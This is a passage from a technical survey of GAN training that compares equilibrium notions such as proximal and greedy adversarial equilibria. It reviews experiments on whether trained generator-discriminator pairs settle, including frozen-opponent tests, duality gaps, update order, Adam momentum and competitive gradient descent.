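The definition contains neither a learning rate nor an order of updates, so the same pair is a proximal equilibrium whether training is alternating or simultaneous and whether the discriminator is fast or slow. The two-parameter games show how much this leaves out. In

V = ½αx² + cxy − ½βy²

suppose that α is negative, β is zero or positive, and the distance is the change in y. The origin is then a λ-proximal equilibrium when λ ≤ c²/(−α) − β. With very small steps, it attracts training when τ > −α/β and c² > −αβ. The coupling c therefore has a large effect on the allowed λ but none on the required learning-rate ratio.

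| V | Largest λ | Settles at the origin, small steps |
|---|---|---|
| −½x² + 1.1xy − ½y² | 0.21 | τ > 1 |
| −½x² + 10xy − ½y² | 99 | τ > 1 |
| −½x² + 1.1xy − 0.005y² | 1.2 | τ > 100 |
| Gaussian example, in u and b | 2 | τ > ½ |
| −x² + 2xy | 2 | never |
| xy | no limit | never, it cycles |
| x² + 10xy + y² | none | τ < 1 |

The games in the top two rows, with c = 1.1 and c = 10, allow very different values of λ but need the same ratio. Reducing β to 0.01, in the third row, allows a larger λ than the first row but requires a discriminator a hundred times as fast. In the game −x² + 2xy, the origin is a 2-proximal equilibrium, but training moves away from it at every ratio. In the last row, training settles at a point where the maximising player is at its worst choice, so the point is not a proximal equilibrium for any λ. Being a proximal equilibrium is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary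 for training to settle at a point.

The same thing happens in the quadratic GAN with one noise input and data that have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The minimax generator lies on the first axis, and its best discriminator is ½x₂². This pair is a λ-proximal equilibrium for every λ up to at least ½, even though the convexity assumption fails. To check this, suppose the generator moves to any other line and the discriminator makes its full best response. At λ = ½, the rise in V is always at least as large as the proximal penalty, and the two are equal when the generator's samples have standard deviation 2 along the second axis.

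Alternating training cannot settle at this pair, because the rate at which the generator turns towards the second axis grows without bound as the discriminator approaches ½x₂². The proximal reply removes this problem by letting the discriminator change direction as soon as the generator does, which a discriminator that takes gradient steps cannot do.

### Gradient steps as paid replies

A more favourable reading would treat the discriminator's gradient step as a limited response and use its size to choose λ. If V is replaced by its straight-line approximation around φ, the best paid reply is

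φ′ = φ + (1/λ)∇φV

A gradient step of size s is therefore an approximate proximal reply with λ = 1/s, where distance is measured in the parameters. In the Gaussian example, this distance agrees with the Sobolev norm for b, the coefficient that matters here.

Alternating training converges with η = 0.1 and τ = 1, and each round multiplies a disturbance in u and b by about 0.94. Yet the discriminator's step size at these settings is 0.1, so λ is 10, well above the limit of 2. The curvature in u is then about −0.67, so the generator should move away.

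Other learning rates do not remove the conflict. Training diverges in the coefficient a when the discriminator's step size is above ¼, so every step size at which it converges corresponds to a λ above 4. As the learning rates shrink towards zero with τ fixed at 1, λ goes to infinity and the proximal condition becomes the Nash condition, which fails even though training still settles.

The explanation is that the discriminator replies many times during training. With w = 1 and a = ½, the slope of V in u is u − 2(u + b), so gradient descent reduces a shift u once the discriminator has made up more than half of it (b is beyond −u/2). A single penalized reply at λ = 2 makes up exactly half, which is why the limit is 2. If the generator stood still at u, each discriminator gradient step of size 0.1 would close 20% of the remaining gap, so three steps would make up 49% of the shift and four would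 make up 59%.

Proximal equilibrium penalizes the discriminator for its total distance from D*. In training, each step starts from the current discriminator, and earlier moves incur no further penalty. Whether the discriminator can respond in time through several small steps depends on how far the generator moves in the meantime. The learning-rate ratio τ, unlike λ, captures this.

### What the notion does establish

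Farnia and Ozdaglar's theorem shows that a W2GAN with no Nash equilibrium can still have a generator-discriminator pair that is stable when the discriminator can respond only to a limited extent, and that the generator in that pair is the one closest to the data. This explains why the generator's gain from shifting its mean in the Gaussian example is temporary, because a modest response from the discriminator removes it.

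A local version would connect this idea to training. Suppose that the generator makes only small changes, that neither player is at a bound, and that V curves downwards in every direction of φ. Let N be the matrix that gives the squared distance for a small change in φ. The generator's curvature after a paid reply is then

V_θθ − V_θφ (V_φφ − λN)⁻¹ V_φθ

At λ = 0, this is the matrix that must be positive definite at a strict local minimax point. The matrix changes continuously with λ, so every strict local minimax point passes the test for some positive λ. Conversely, lowering λ can only raise the curvature, so any point that passes for a positive λ is a strict local minimax point.

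Locally, then, requiring that some positive λ exist adds nothing to the local minimax condition. Fiez and Ratliff's theorem covers these points and explains why training settles there when the discriminator learns fast enough. The size of λ does add information, because it measures how small a discriminator response is enough to hold the generator in place. This can be tested on trained networks by freezing a copy of the discriminator and penalizing each response for its distance from that copy as the generator continues to train.

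In *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) also use the term "proximal", but for games in which each player's loss is convex in its own strategy. Given a function f, they ask how much a player would have gained by replacing every past strategy x with the point x′ that minimises f(x′) + ½‖x′ − x‖². They prove that a player using gradient descent over T rounds keeps this gain to order √T, for every such f at once. If all players use gradient descent, the average gain per round tends to zero, and the record of all their moves approaches a proximal correlated equilibrium.

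Unlike Farnia and Ozdaglar's theorems, this result concerns gradient descent. But it describes the whole history of play, so the players can keep cycling while that history satisfies the condition. It also requires losses that are convex in the players' weights, and GAN losses are not.

### Greedy adversarial equilibrium

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020), in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, limit the discriminator differently. It may move any distance without penalty, but only along paths that a simple optimiser could find. They chose this limit because the opponent in such a game is usually an algorithm, with no way to find a global maximum.

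With the generator fixed, a path from the discriminator's current parameters is ε-greedy if V never falls along it faster than ε per unit of distance, and at every point V either rises faster than ε or curves upwards by more than √(Lε). Here L bounds how quickly the second derivatives of V can change. The curvature condition lets the discriminator leave a local minimum or saddle point, where the gradient is zero. The greedy max is the highest value of V at the end of any such path.

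A pair is a greedy adversarial equilibrium if it meets two requirements:

- The discriminator is at an approximate local maximum. Its gradient has length at most ε, and V does not curve upwards in any direction by more than √(Lε).
- The generator is at an approximate local minimum of the greedy max, with the discriminator's paths starting from its current position.

The greedy max can jump, which complicates the second requirement. Mangoubi and Vishnoi give the example V = cos(x + y)·sin(2x + 2y) − e^(−x²). When x + y crosses −0.62, the discriminator starts climbing towards a different local maximum, and the greedy max jumps by 0.77. They handle such jumps by averaging the greedy max over random shifts of the generator's parameters of size σ. Averaging alone could move a local minimum, so they first cap the function at its value at the candidate point, so that only moves that would help the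 generator affect the average. The capped and averaged function must have a gradient of length at most ε and curve downwards by no more than √ε.

Their main theorem is that such an equilibrium exists for any V that is bounded and whose second derivatives change at a limited rate, provided that σ is not too large. No comparable guarantee holds for local Nash equilibria, which V = sin(x + y) lacks, or for local minimax points. The proof constructs the equilibrium with an algorithm that can start anywhere:

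1. The discriminator climbs to an approximate local maximum. It follows the gradient where the gradient is large, and otherwise moves in the direction in which V curves upwards most.
2. The generator searches for a change that lowers V by at least a fixed amount after the discriminator has climbed again. It estimates directions from values of V at random nearby points, because the greedy max has no usable gradient.
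3. If the search succeeds, both players move to their new positions and the search starts again. If it fails, the algorithm stops.

Each successful search lowers the value of V after the discriminator's climb, and V is bounded, so the algorithm must stop. With probability at least 9/10, it returns an equilibrium after a number of evaluations polynomial in the number of parameters and 1/ε. Computing the greedy max exactly could require checking infinitely many paths, so the algorithm follows only one. This makes no difference at an approximate local maximum, because no greedy path leads away from it.

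In the Gaussian example, V is unbounded, since it falls without limit as u grows with the discriminator fixed, so the theorem does not cover it. The idea still gives the right point. V is concave in a and b, so with ε = 0 the discriminator can climb to its best reply, and the greedy max is ½(2 − |w|)² + ½u². The generator minimises this at w = 1 and u = 0.

The guarantee depends on the discriminator stopping at local maxima. Mangoubi and Vishnoi acknowledge that the generator might have an incentive to change its parameters if the discriminator used a method such as simulated annealing, which can accept temporary decreases in its objective to reach a higher maximum. Such a discriminator would be closer to the one in the global minimax solution.

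*A Convergent and Dimension-Independent First-Order Algorithm for Min-Max Optimization* (Keswani, Mangoubi and colleagues, 2020) presents a version that uses no second derivatives. The generator proposes a random step, which in GAN training is a step along a noisy gradient. The discriminator then runs gradient ascent until its gradient is small. If V has fallen enough, both players keep their moves. Otherwise the algorithm usually rejects them, and its chance of accepting them shrinks over time. The number of gradient evaluations it needs does not depend on the number of parameters.

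This method needs less computation, but its definition of equilibrium is weaker. It only requires that random proposals rarely help the generator and that the discriminator's gradient is small, which could be true at a local minimum. The origin of V = x² + 10xy + y² meets this definition, although y = 0 is the worst choice of y there. It does not meet Mangoubi and Vishnoi's stricter definition.

Neither definition explains why ordinary alternating training settles, because both algorithms test the discriminator's response before accepting a generator move, whereas alternating training accepts every step. In the bounded, smooth game V = sin x · sin y, for example, the origin is a greedy adversarial equilibrium at every accuracy ε, because any change in x lets the discriminator reach a value of at least 0. But with very small steps, training that starts near the origin keeps (cos x)^τ · cos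 y constant, so it circles the origin forever, whatever the learning-rate ratio τ.

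## Tests on trained networks

Several groups have tested whether trained GANs had reached an equilibrium. The simplest method, the frozen-opponent test, keeps one network fixed and continues training the other. At a local Nash equilibrium, no small change to the network still being trained should lower its loss. Other studies measured how each network's loss curves at the end of training, or combined two frozen-opponent tests into a single number. All of this work dates from 2018 to 2021, before R3GAN and the one-step generators, and most of it used small convolutional networks.

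### Freezing the discriminator

Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on the CelebA face photographs. They used a Wasserstein GAN that limits the discriminator's slope by clipping its weights, WGAN-GP, and SN-GAN, which combines the original GAN objective with spectral normalisation. Each run lasted 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator steps for each. They then fixed the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps with the same optimiser. In all six cases the objective fell quickly from the start and the images lost their quality.

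In 2021, Sidheekh and colleagues repeated the test with SN-GAN on MNIST, CelebA and CIFAR-10, with the same result. They also computed the largest eigenvalues of the generator's matrix of second derivatives. Some were positive and some were negative, but none can be negative at a local minimum.

This result is good evidence that the trained pairs were not Nash equilibria. It is much weaker evidence about whether they were fixed points, because freezing the discriminator gives the same result at a fixed point that is not a Nash equilibrium and in a run that never reached a fixed point.

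In the Gaussian example, training settles at the minimax solution. With the discriminator frozen there, V = ½ − ½u². If the generator starts at u = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1, each step increases u by 10%, so V has fallen by only 0.007 after 50 steps but by about 95 after 100. In the game V = xy, alternating training cycles around a Nash equilibrium. If y is frozen at 0.1 when x is 0, V falls by 0.001 at every step indefinitely at the same learning rate. The generator can improve here only because training was still circling the equilibrium when y was frozen.

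The rapid fall that Farnia and Ozdaglar saw looks more like the immediate fall in the cycling game than the slow start at a fixed point. But a fall from a fixed point could also look rapid in their experiments. Their optimisers, Adam and RMSprop, divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a tiny but consistent gradient soon produces full-sized steps. Random batches also push the generator off a saddle straight away, and a slow start of 100 steps would hardly show on a plot of 10,000. Gradients from before the freeze would have been a better check, but Farnia and Ozdaglar don't report them.

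### Letting the discriminator reply

Farnia and Ozdaglar then ran the test on the proximal objective with λ = 0.1. Before each generator step, they trained the discriminator for 50 Adam steps, starting from the frozen discriminator and penalizing movement away from it. The generator then took its step against the resulting discriminator.

This time the objective and the images changed little in five of the six cases. In the sixth, WGAN-GP on CelebA, the objective still fell, but by a third as much as in the plain test. They concluded that these GANs can converge to local proximal equilibria.

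The choice of λ makes this test easy to pass. In the Gaussian example, the minimax solution passes for every λ up to 2, and at λ = 0.1 the discriminator's best reply offsets 95% of any shift in the generator's mean. If a discriminator's slope never exceeds 1, even reversing that slope at every real image incurs a penalty of at most (0.1/2) × 2² = 0.2. The test is therefore close to one that allows the discriminator any reply, which every minimax solution passes by definition.

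The procedure also resembles ordinary training with 50 discriminator steps per generator step instead of five. One difference is that the discriminator restarts from the same frozen weights each time, so its 50 steps have to make up for everything that has changed in the generator since the test began. Passing therefore shows that 50 steps were enough to respond to those changes, but the generator may still have been moving.

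A training run that cycles can also pass the proximal test. For example, with V = xy, y frozen at 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the proximal objective is 0.1x + 5x². Its minimum is −0.0005, at x = −0.01, so a generator starting at x = 0 moves slightly and stops. Under the plain test, V would fall without limit from the same starting pair.

Together, the plain and proximal tests support the claim that the generator could gain a lot against the frozen discriminator, and that in most cases 50 steps of discriminator training were enough to remove the gain. This is a narrower claim than convergence to a proximal equilibrium.

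### Freezing the generator

Schäfer and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten digits for 9,000 simultaneous steps, then stopped the generator and trained only the discriminator. The discriminator's loss quickly fell to nearly zero, whereas it stayed level when both networks kept training.

Schäfer and colleagues also trained the generator for a few steps against this over-trained discriminator, and the discriminator's loss rose sharply. The loss rose only slowly when they used the original discriminator. They argue that a discriminator makes itself vulnerable by exploiting a frozen generator, and that the threat of a counterattack keeps it from exploiting the generator in the same way during joint training, as their hypothesis of competitive regularization predicts.

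If the GAN had settled, the discriminator's improvement would be evidence that it had not settled at a Nash equilibrium, a local minimax point or a proximal equilibrium. But joint training would eventually have diverged, so the frozen generator and discriminator were probably not at a fixed point of any kind. The paper describes a network without spectral normalisation and mentions no gradient penalty for this experiment. Without either, a discriminator can more easily memorise the training images, so the drop to near zero may not occur in GANs that use the R1 gradient penalty.

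Another of their experiments measured how fast a discriminator improves. They stopped GAN training on CIFAR-10 at several points, which gave generators of different quality, and trained a new discriminator against each one. They started every discriminator from a network already trained to classify the images, so that the results would not include the time needed to learn basic visual features. All the discriminators eventually reached nearly perfect accuracy, but they took longer against better generators. Even the better generators were therefore far from the equilibrium of a realizable game, where no discriminator can do better than guessing. Because the discriminators were new, the experiment does not show whether the original ones were at a local maximum.

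### Eigenvalues at the end of training

A more direct approach is to look at the derivatives at the point where training ends. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* for the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a one-dimensional mixture of two normal distributions.

They joined the two networks' gradients into one vector and computed the matrix of its derivatives with respect to all the weights. For small steps, the point where training ended is attracting if every eigenvalue of this matrix has a positive real part, and nonzero imaginary parts mean that the weights rotate around it. They also checked that the gradients were small near the end points, which was not checked in the frozen-opponent tests.

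"A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks" also introduces the path-angle, which takes less computation than eigenvalues. It follows a straight line from the initial weights through the trained weights and slightly beyond, and at each point computes the cosine of the angle between the line and the joint gradient. Around a point that attracts without rotation, the cosine changes sign as the line passes the point. Pure rotation produces a bump instead, because the gradient is at right angles to the line except very close to the centre.

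Every GAN tested showed the bump. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it appeared with a sign switch, which indicates both attraction and rotation. Most end points looked attracting. At least one was not, because it had eigenvalues with negative real parts, but its samples were about as good as those from attracting points. With the non-saturating loss the eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, while with WGAN-GP they were shifted towards positive real parts.

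Alternating training should help most where the rotation is strong. For example, the game V = x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2 has eigenvalues 1 ± 10i, and alternating training solves it at about five times the highest learning rate at which simultaneous training converges.

Berard and colleagues then computed the curvature of each network's loss separately. The generator was at a saddle point in every case, so none of the end points was a local Nash equilibrium. This does not rule out local minimax points, where V can also curve downwards for the generator, as it does in the Gaussian example.

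The results for the discriminator varied. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was also at a saddle point, which a local minimax point does not allow. That run is the best evidence here for a point that is stable only because both networks are training. In the other cases, the discriminator's largest eigenvalues were consistent with a local optimum. Whether those end points were local minimax points depends on the generator's curvature after accounting for the discriminator's response, which Berard and colleagues did not compute.

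There are several reasons for caution about the finding that most end points were attracting:

- They computed only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude. One large negative eigenvalue is enough to prove that the generator is at a saddle point, but a small one that they missed could still make the whole system unstable.
- The reported runs did not use ordinary alternating training. For the mixture they used the extragradient method, with its trial steps, and for images they used ExtraAdam, which combines this with Adam. When they tried plain gradient descent on the mixture, the gradients kept fluctuating and training did not seem to converge. Ordinary Adam gave similar results on images but sometimes ended at unstable points.
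- They picked the end points for their sample quality, from several checkpoints close together.
- The matrix treats both networks as if they learned at the same rate. In the MNIST runs with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator's learning rate was a quarter of the generator's.

The ratio of learning rates, τ, could change the result of a test. In the Gaussian example, an eigenvalue test at equal learning rates correctly shows that the minimax solution attracts training, but at τ = ¼ training spirals away from it.

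Berard and colleagues also give a small example of a point that attracts training even though it is a saddle of the generator's loss. The generator has two parameters and the discriminator has one. With the discriminator fixed, the generator can lower its loss by moving in one direction. When it does, the discriminator's response rotates the saddle until that direction leads uphill. They compare this to a ball on a saddle-shaped surface, which stays near the middle if the saddle spins fast enough.

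### The duality gap

A frozen-opponent test gives a yes or no answer. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed a number instead, the duality gap, which adds up what each network could gain against the other while it is frozen:

DG(G, D) = max over D′ of V(G, D′) − min over G′ of V(G′, D)

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

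In the payoff table from the introduction, the minimax solution (G1, D2) has a gap of 2 − 1 = 1, and the other three cells have gaps of 2, 2 and 3. The gap can be misleading when no equilibrium exists, as in the Gaussian example. The smallest possible gap there is ½, at the minimax generator with a constant discriminator, but training does not stay at that point because the discriminator can improve. Training settles at the minimax solution, where the gap is infinite.

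Nobody can compute the exact gap for neural networks, so Grnarova and colleagues estimated it. They copied both networks, trained each copy for a fixed number of steps against the frozen opponent, and measured V on data that had not been used to train the GAN or the copies. On mixtures of normal distributions, the gap went to zero in runs that learned the whole mixture. It was large and oscillated in runs where the generator kept switching between parts of the mixture. When a GAN had collapsed to a single MNIST digit, the gap was flat but not zero. In another run, the gap decreased for 40,000 steps and then rose as the generator collapsed.

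They also compared four GANs on CIFAR-10, scoring all of them on the original objective, V. The table uses their reported values to split each gap into a generator's share and a discriminator's share. Both are measured from −log 4, or about −1.39, which is the value of V when the generator matches the data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The generator's share is how far V rises above this level when the generator faces the best discriminator found. The discriminator's share is how far V falls below it when the discriminator faces the best generator found.

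| GAN | FID | Duality gap | Generator's share | Discriminator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating loss | 28.65 | 2.36 | 0.32 | 2.04 |
| With spectral normalisation | 22.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| With spectral normalisation and gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| WGAN-GP | 72.23 | 4.53 | 1.19 | 3.34 |

In every row, most of the gap comes from how easily a generator can exploit the frozen discriminator. Spectral normalisation reduced that part of the gap by a factor of about 15, while FID improved only from 28.65 to 22.25. A small gap therefore partly reflects how well the discriminator is constrained.

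The gap of 0.21 for the spectrally normalised GAN seems to conflict with the frozen-discriminator tests, in which the SN-GAN generator improved rapidly. Part of the difference may come from how long the copies train. An estimate from a limited number of steps tends to understate the true gap, because the copies have not found the best replies, and a short enough test makes almost any pair of networks look close to equilibrium. Sidheekh and colleagues used about 100 to 400 steps in their image experiments, and Farnia and Ozdaglar used 10,000.

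Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, also found that the estimated gap is zero at any fixed point, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium, because both gradients are zero there and the copies never move. They therefore add random noise to each copy's weights before training it. In the Gaussian example, the infinite gap goes undetected if the generator's copy starts exactly at u = 0, but soon shows up if the copy starts at 0.001.

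Both versions were tested on mixtures and images, with the copies trained for 400 steps in the image experiments. When GAN training succeeded on MNIST, both estimates approached zero. When it diverged, the original estimate still went to almost zero, while the version with noise stayed clearly positive.

Sidheekh and colleagues attribute the false zeros to fixed points that are not Nash equilibria. The original generator loss could also cause them, because it is flat when the discriminator is confident, and a copied generator then makes little progress even far from an equilibrium. Adding noise would help in that case too. Sidheekh and colleagues recommend noise about as large as the standard deviation of the weights. With noise that large, a positive result shows that a better reply exists but not that it is close by.

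### The proximal duality gap

Since a GAN can produce good images without being at a Nash equilibrium, a low duality gap is the wrong thing to expect of it. In 2021, Sidheekh and colleagues replaced V in the second term with the proximal objective:

DG_λ(G, D) = max over D′ of V(G, D′) − min over G′ of V_λ(G′, D)

For positive λ, the gap is zero exactly at a proximal equilibrium. At the minimax solution of the Gaussian example, both terms equal ½ when λ is in the allowed range, so the gap is 0 rather than infinite. They also proved that the gap is at least as large as the generator's divergence from the data minus the smallest divergence any allowed generator can reach. A gap of zero therefore means the generator is the best available, even in a non-realizable game.

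The proximal and ordinary gaps were estimated throughout the training of a weight-clipped Wasserstein GAN and an SN-GAN on three datasets, with λ = 0.1 and 20 steps for each discriminator reply. The proximal gap levelled off close to zero, while the ordinary gap did not follow the improvement in the images. The table shows the correlation between each gap and FID during training.

| Dataset | Wasserstein GAN, ordinary gap | Wasserstein GAN, proximal gap | SN-GAN, ordinary gap | SN-GAN, proximal gap |
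|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| CelebA | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

The proximal gap is the better measure of progress, but this does not show that the networks reached a proximal equilibrium. As λ approaches zero, the second term becomes a constant that does not depend on the current discriminator. Only the generator's score against its best discriminator still varies, so the gap reflects image quality almost entirely. Grnarova and colleagues had already found that this score alone follows FID closely, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.94 in their four GANs. At λ = 0.1, one would therefore expect a high correlation with FID whether or not the weights had settled.

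Sidheekh and colleagues also used the proximal gap to choose the number of discriminator steps per generator step for the Wasserstein GAN on MNIST. After 20 passes through the data, both the gap and the images were worse with more discriminator steps, and training diverged at around ten steps. This may not contradict the theory that a faster discriminator helps training settle, because their discriminator already had four times the generator's learning rate, and a discriminator that is too fast overshoots even in the Gaussian example.

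Their most useful experiment for judging equilibrium varied λ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 on the trained Wasserstein GANs. The gap stayed close to zero up to λ of about 10 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA and about 10,000 on MNIST, then rose sharply. Their penalty omits the factor ½, so these limits correspond to 20 and 20,000 on Farnia and Ozdaglar's scale. This is a stronger result than passing at λ = 0.1, because it suggests that even a much more restricted discriminator can keep the generator from moving away.

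They infer that the MNIST run was closer to a Nash equilibrium than the others. That does not follow, because the limit on λ also depends on how steep the discriminator is. If every allowed discriminator in a Wasserstein GAN becomes ten times flatter, V shrinks by a factor of 10 and the penalty by a factor of 100, so the same behaviour appears at a λ ten times as large. Their MNIST discriminator had the same limit on each weight as the others but a quarter as many channels, so it may well have been much flatter. Dividing out the discriminator's typical slope would make the three limits comparable.

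## Experiments that change the training procedure

Frozen-opponent tests examine two networks after training ends. Other experiments change one part of the training procedure and compare the results. For example, if taking turns makes GANs settle, simultaneous steps should make real GANs worse. Nearly all the researchers who ran such experiments measured image quality, so their results are only indirect evidence about convergence.

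### Update order

Rosca and colleagues compared simultaneous and alternating training on CIFAR-10. They used the original zero-sum loss and the architecture of an earlier spectrally normalised GAN, with millions of parameters in each network. They trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), without momentum or rescaling, to isolate the effect of update order. Plain SGD is an unusual choice because it often collapses in GAN training, according to *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026), so most people prefer Adam or a similar optimiser.

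One study tried four learning rates for each network, from 0.001 to 0.05, with five random seeds, and plotted the best 10% of the models. Alternating training reached much higher Inception Scores than simultaneous training. With equal learning rates, training also improved under a Runge–Kutta method, which follows the path of infinitely small steps far more closely than ordinary gradient steps do. Both results fit the small games, where simultaneous steps of finite size add an outward push that infinitely small steps lack.

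In a second sweep, Rosca and colleagues varied the learning-rate ratio τ from 0.1 to 5. Alternating training did best when τ was above ½, while simultaneous training gained no advantage from those ratios. They present this as support for their modified losses, in which the generator's term in P changes sign at τ = ½. But that threshold depends on how they measure time. A simpler possible explanation is that low ratios did badly because the generator's steps were too large. The researchers drew the discriminator's learning rate from between 0.001 and 0.01 and set the generator's from the ratio, so the generator's rate was between 0.01 and 0.1 at τ = 0.1, but only between 0.0002 and 0.002 at τ = 5.

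The simultaneous runs look closer to V = xy, where simultaneous training spirals outwards at every ratio. They do not match the Gaussian example, where a faster discriminator helps simultaneous and alternating training about equally.

The most informative experiment removed the outward push directly. Rosca and colleagues cancelled the terms in the simultaneous losses that reward a large gradient for the opponent by adding (η/4)P to the generator's loss and (τη/4)Q to the discriminator's, where P and Q are the squared lengths of the discriminator's and generator's gradients. Simultaneous training then reached the same peak score as Adam, about 7.5, but needed more steps. It also matched the Runge–Kutta method. Unlike Adam's, its score did not fall when training continued, but it varied more between seeds.

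They caution that the gain holds for the sweep as a whole, not necessarily at any particular learning rate. In alternating training, cancelling both terms could make results worse, while cancelling only the discriminator's term mainly made results less sensitive to the learning rates.

The same correction does not make training on V = xy converge. With equal learning rates, each corrected simultaneous round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η⁴/4). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 1.3% over 1,000 rounds, compared with 145-fold without the correction, so the parameters keep circling the equilibrium at almost the same distance. If image GANs behave similarly, removing the outward push could be enough for good images even though the weights never settle.

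When Rosca and colleagues switched the generator to the non-saturating loss, the order of the updates made little difference. Many practitioners use this loss, so the result is a serious problem for any explanation of GAN stability that relies on alternating updates. It also fits Goodfellow's 2016 advice to use simultaneous steps.

The two losses behave almost identically near a solution where the generator matches the data, so the difference in the image experiments probably arises further from that solution, where the zero-sum loss gives the generator very little gradient. Alternation clearly helps zero-sum training with plain SGD, but this experiment gives little reason to think that alternation is why GANs in general appear to settle.

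### Momentum in Adam

Most GANs use Adam, which the theory of plain gradient steps does not cover. Adam rescales gradients and follows a running average of past ones. The momentum β is the fraction of the old average that it keeps at each step.

Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, derived a smooth motion that closely approximates Adam when both players update simultaneously. They found that lower momentum (a smaller β) lets training converge over a wider range of learning rates in games, whereas high momentum usually helps in ordinary minimisation. They also proved that Adam diverges on every bilinear game, whatever the optimiser's settings.

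Their formula explains this for the game V = xy, where the distance from the equilibrium grows, close to that point, at a rate proportional to (1 + β)/(1 − β) for momentum β. This factor is 19 at β = 0.9, 3 at β = 0.5, 1 at β = 0 and ⅓ at β = −0.5. Lower momentum therefore slows the outward spiral but never reverses it. At β = 0.5, a common setting for GANs, the distance grows at about a sixth of the rate at β = 0.9.

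In GAN experiments, Feng and colleagues found that smaller or negative momentum gave lower FID and smaller gradients. Gradient size is more relevant to settling than FID, because gradients must be zero at an unconstrained fixed point. But gradients are also small wherever the loss is flat, and their theory predicts that low momentum steers training towards flatter regions. The result is encouraging but does not show that the weights had converged. The theory also assumes exact gradients and does not cover alternating steps.

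### Proximal training

Farnia and Ozdaglar turned the proximal equilibrium into a training method. It replaces V with the proximal objective V_λ, and each round has three steps:

1. Keep a fixed copy of the current discriminator.
2. Train the discriminator for 20 Adam steps on V, minus a penalty of λ/2 times the average squared difference between its slopes and the copy's at real images.
3. Take one generator step against the resulting discriminator.

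The next round makes a new copy, so the penalty limits how far the discriminator can move in one round but does not tie it to any permanent position.

They measured Inception Scores on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of GAN, each at two network widths.

| GAN | Width | Ordinary training | Proximal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-clipped Wasserstein GAN | 64 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Weight-clipped Wasserstein GAN | 128 | 2.52 | 4.23 |
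| SN-GAN | 64 | 5.12 | 5.72 |
| SN-GAN | 128 | 5.62 | 6.12 |

The published version, *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, gives the same scores. Proximal training did better in every row, but the smallest gain, 0.40, is only two to three times the spread reported for each score. The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since the wider Wasserstein GAN did much worse than the narrow one under ordinary training. All the scores are well below the 7.5 that Rosca and colleagues obtained with Adam on a different architecture.

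Farnia and Ozdaglar gave proximal training more compute than ordinary training. It used 20 discriminator steps per generator step instead of five, and each step took more computation because the penalty requires differentiating the discriminator's slopes. Neither version's main text compares proximal training with ordinary training that uses 20 discriminator steps or the same computing time.

Some of the gain could therefore come from training the discriminator for longer, though the penalty may matter too. When Sidheekh and colleagues gave a weight-clipped Wasserstein GAN extra discriminator steps on MNIST, its images got worse, and the penalty might prevent that by limiting each round's movement. Running both methods with 20 steps would separate the two effects.

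In the Gaussian example, proximal training behaves much like ordinary training with a fast discriminator. Suppose the discriminator finds its best penalised reply exactly in each round. Its linear coefficient then becomes

b′ = (λb − 2u)/(2 + λ)

and the generator moves u using this new value. With w held at its bound, small disturbances die out whenever λ is below 2/η. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20, which is ten times the largest λ at which the minimax solution is a proximal equilibrium. The limits differ because moves from earlier rounds incur no further penalty in training.

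Here 1/λ acts as the discriminator's learning rate, so 1/(λη) is in effect the learning-rate ratio. The condition λ < 2/η requires this ratio to exceed ½, which is also the threshold for ordinary training with small steps. The advantage is that an exact penalised reply cannot overshoot, whereas ordinary training at η = 0.1 diverges once τ exceeds 2.5. One would therefore expect a faster, better-controlled discriminator to produce the higher Inception Scores, whether or not the networks end near a proximal equilibrium.

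### Competitive gradient descent

In ordinary gradient training, each player ignores the step its opponent is about to take. Schäfer and colleagues tested a method called competitive gradient descent, in which each step allows for the opponent's. The two steps, Δx and Δy, solve

Δx = −η(∇x V + V_xy Δy)

Δy = η(∇y V + V_yx Δx)

where V_xy and V_yx hold the mixed second derivatives of V. Without those terms, this is simultaneous training.

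For V = xy, competitive gradient descent updates the parameters to x′ = (x − ηy)/(1 + η²) and y′ = (y + ηx)/(1 + η²). Each round divides their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), whereas simultaneous training multiplies it by the same factor. After 1,000 rounds at η = 0.1, this method has reduced the distance by a factor of about 145.

On CIFAR-10, Schäfer and colleagues added a rule that adapts the learning rates and compared the result with Adam. They used an existing architecture designed for WGAN-GP and tested both the Wasserstein loss and the original GAN loss, each with weight decay, spectral normalisation, a gradient penalty or no regularisation. They trained the two networks simultaneously, except that WGAN-GP with Adam used its usual five discriminator steps per generator step.

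Competitive gradient descent with the Wasserstein loss and no regularisation achieved the best Inception Score, and FID gave the same result. The method often did much better than Adam on the same model and was rarely much worse. With the original loss and either no regularisation or slight weight decay, it was erratic but still scored higher than Adam. Adam used the non-saturating loss in these comparisons because it broke down completely on the zero-sum one.

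The method solves for the two steps iteratively, repeatedly multiplying second derivatives by vectors. Measured by the number of gradients and such products, it was significantly slower than training a spectrally normalised Wasserstein GAN with Adam.

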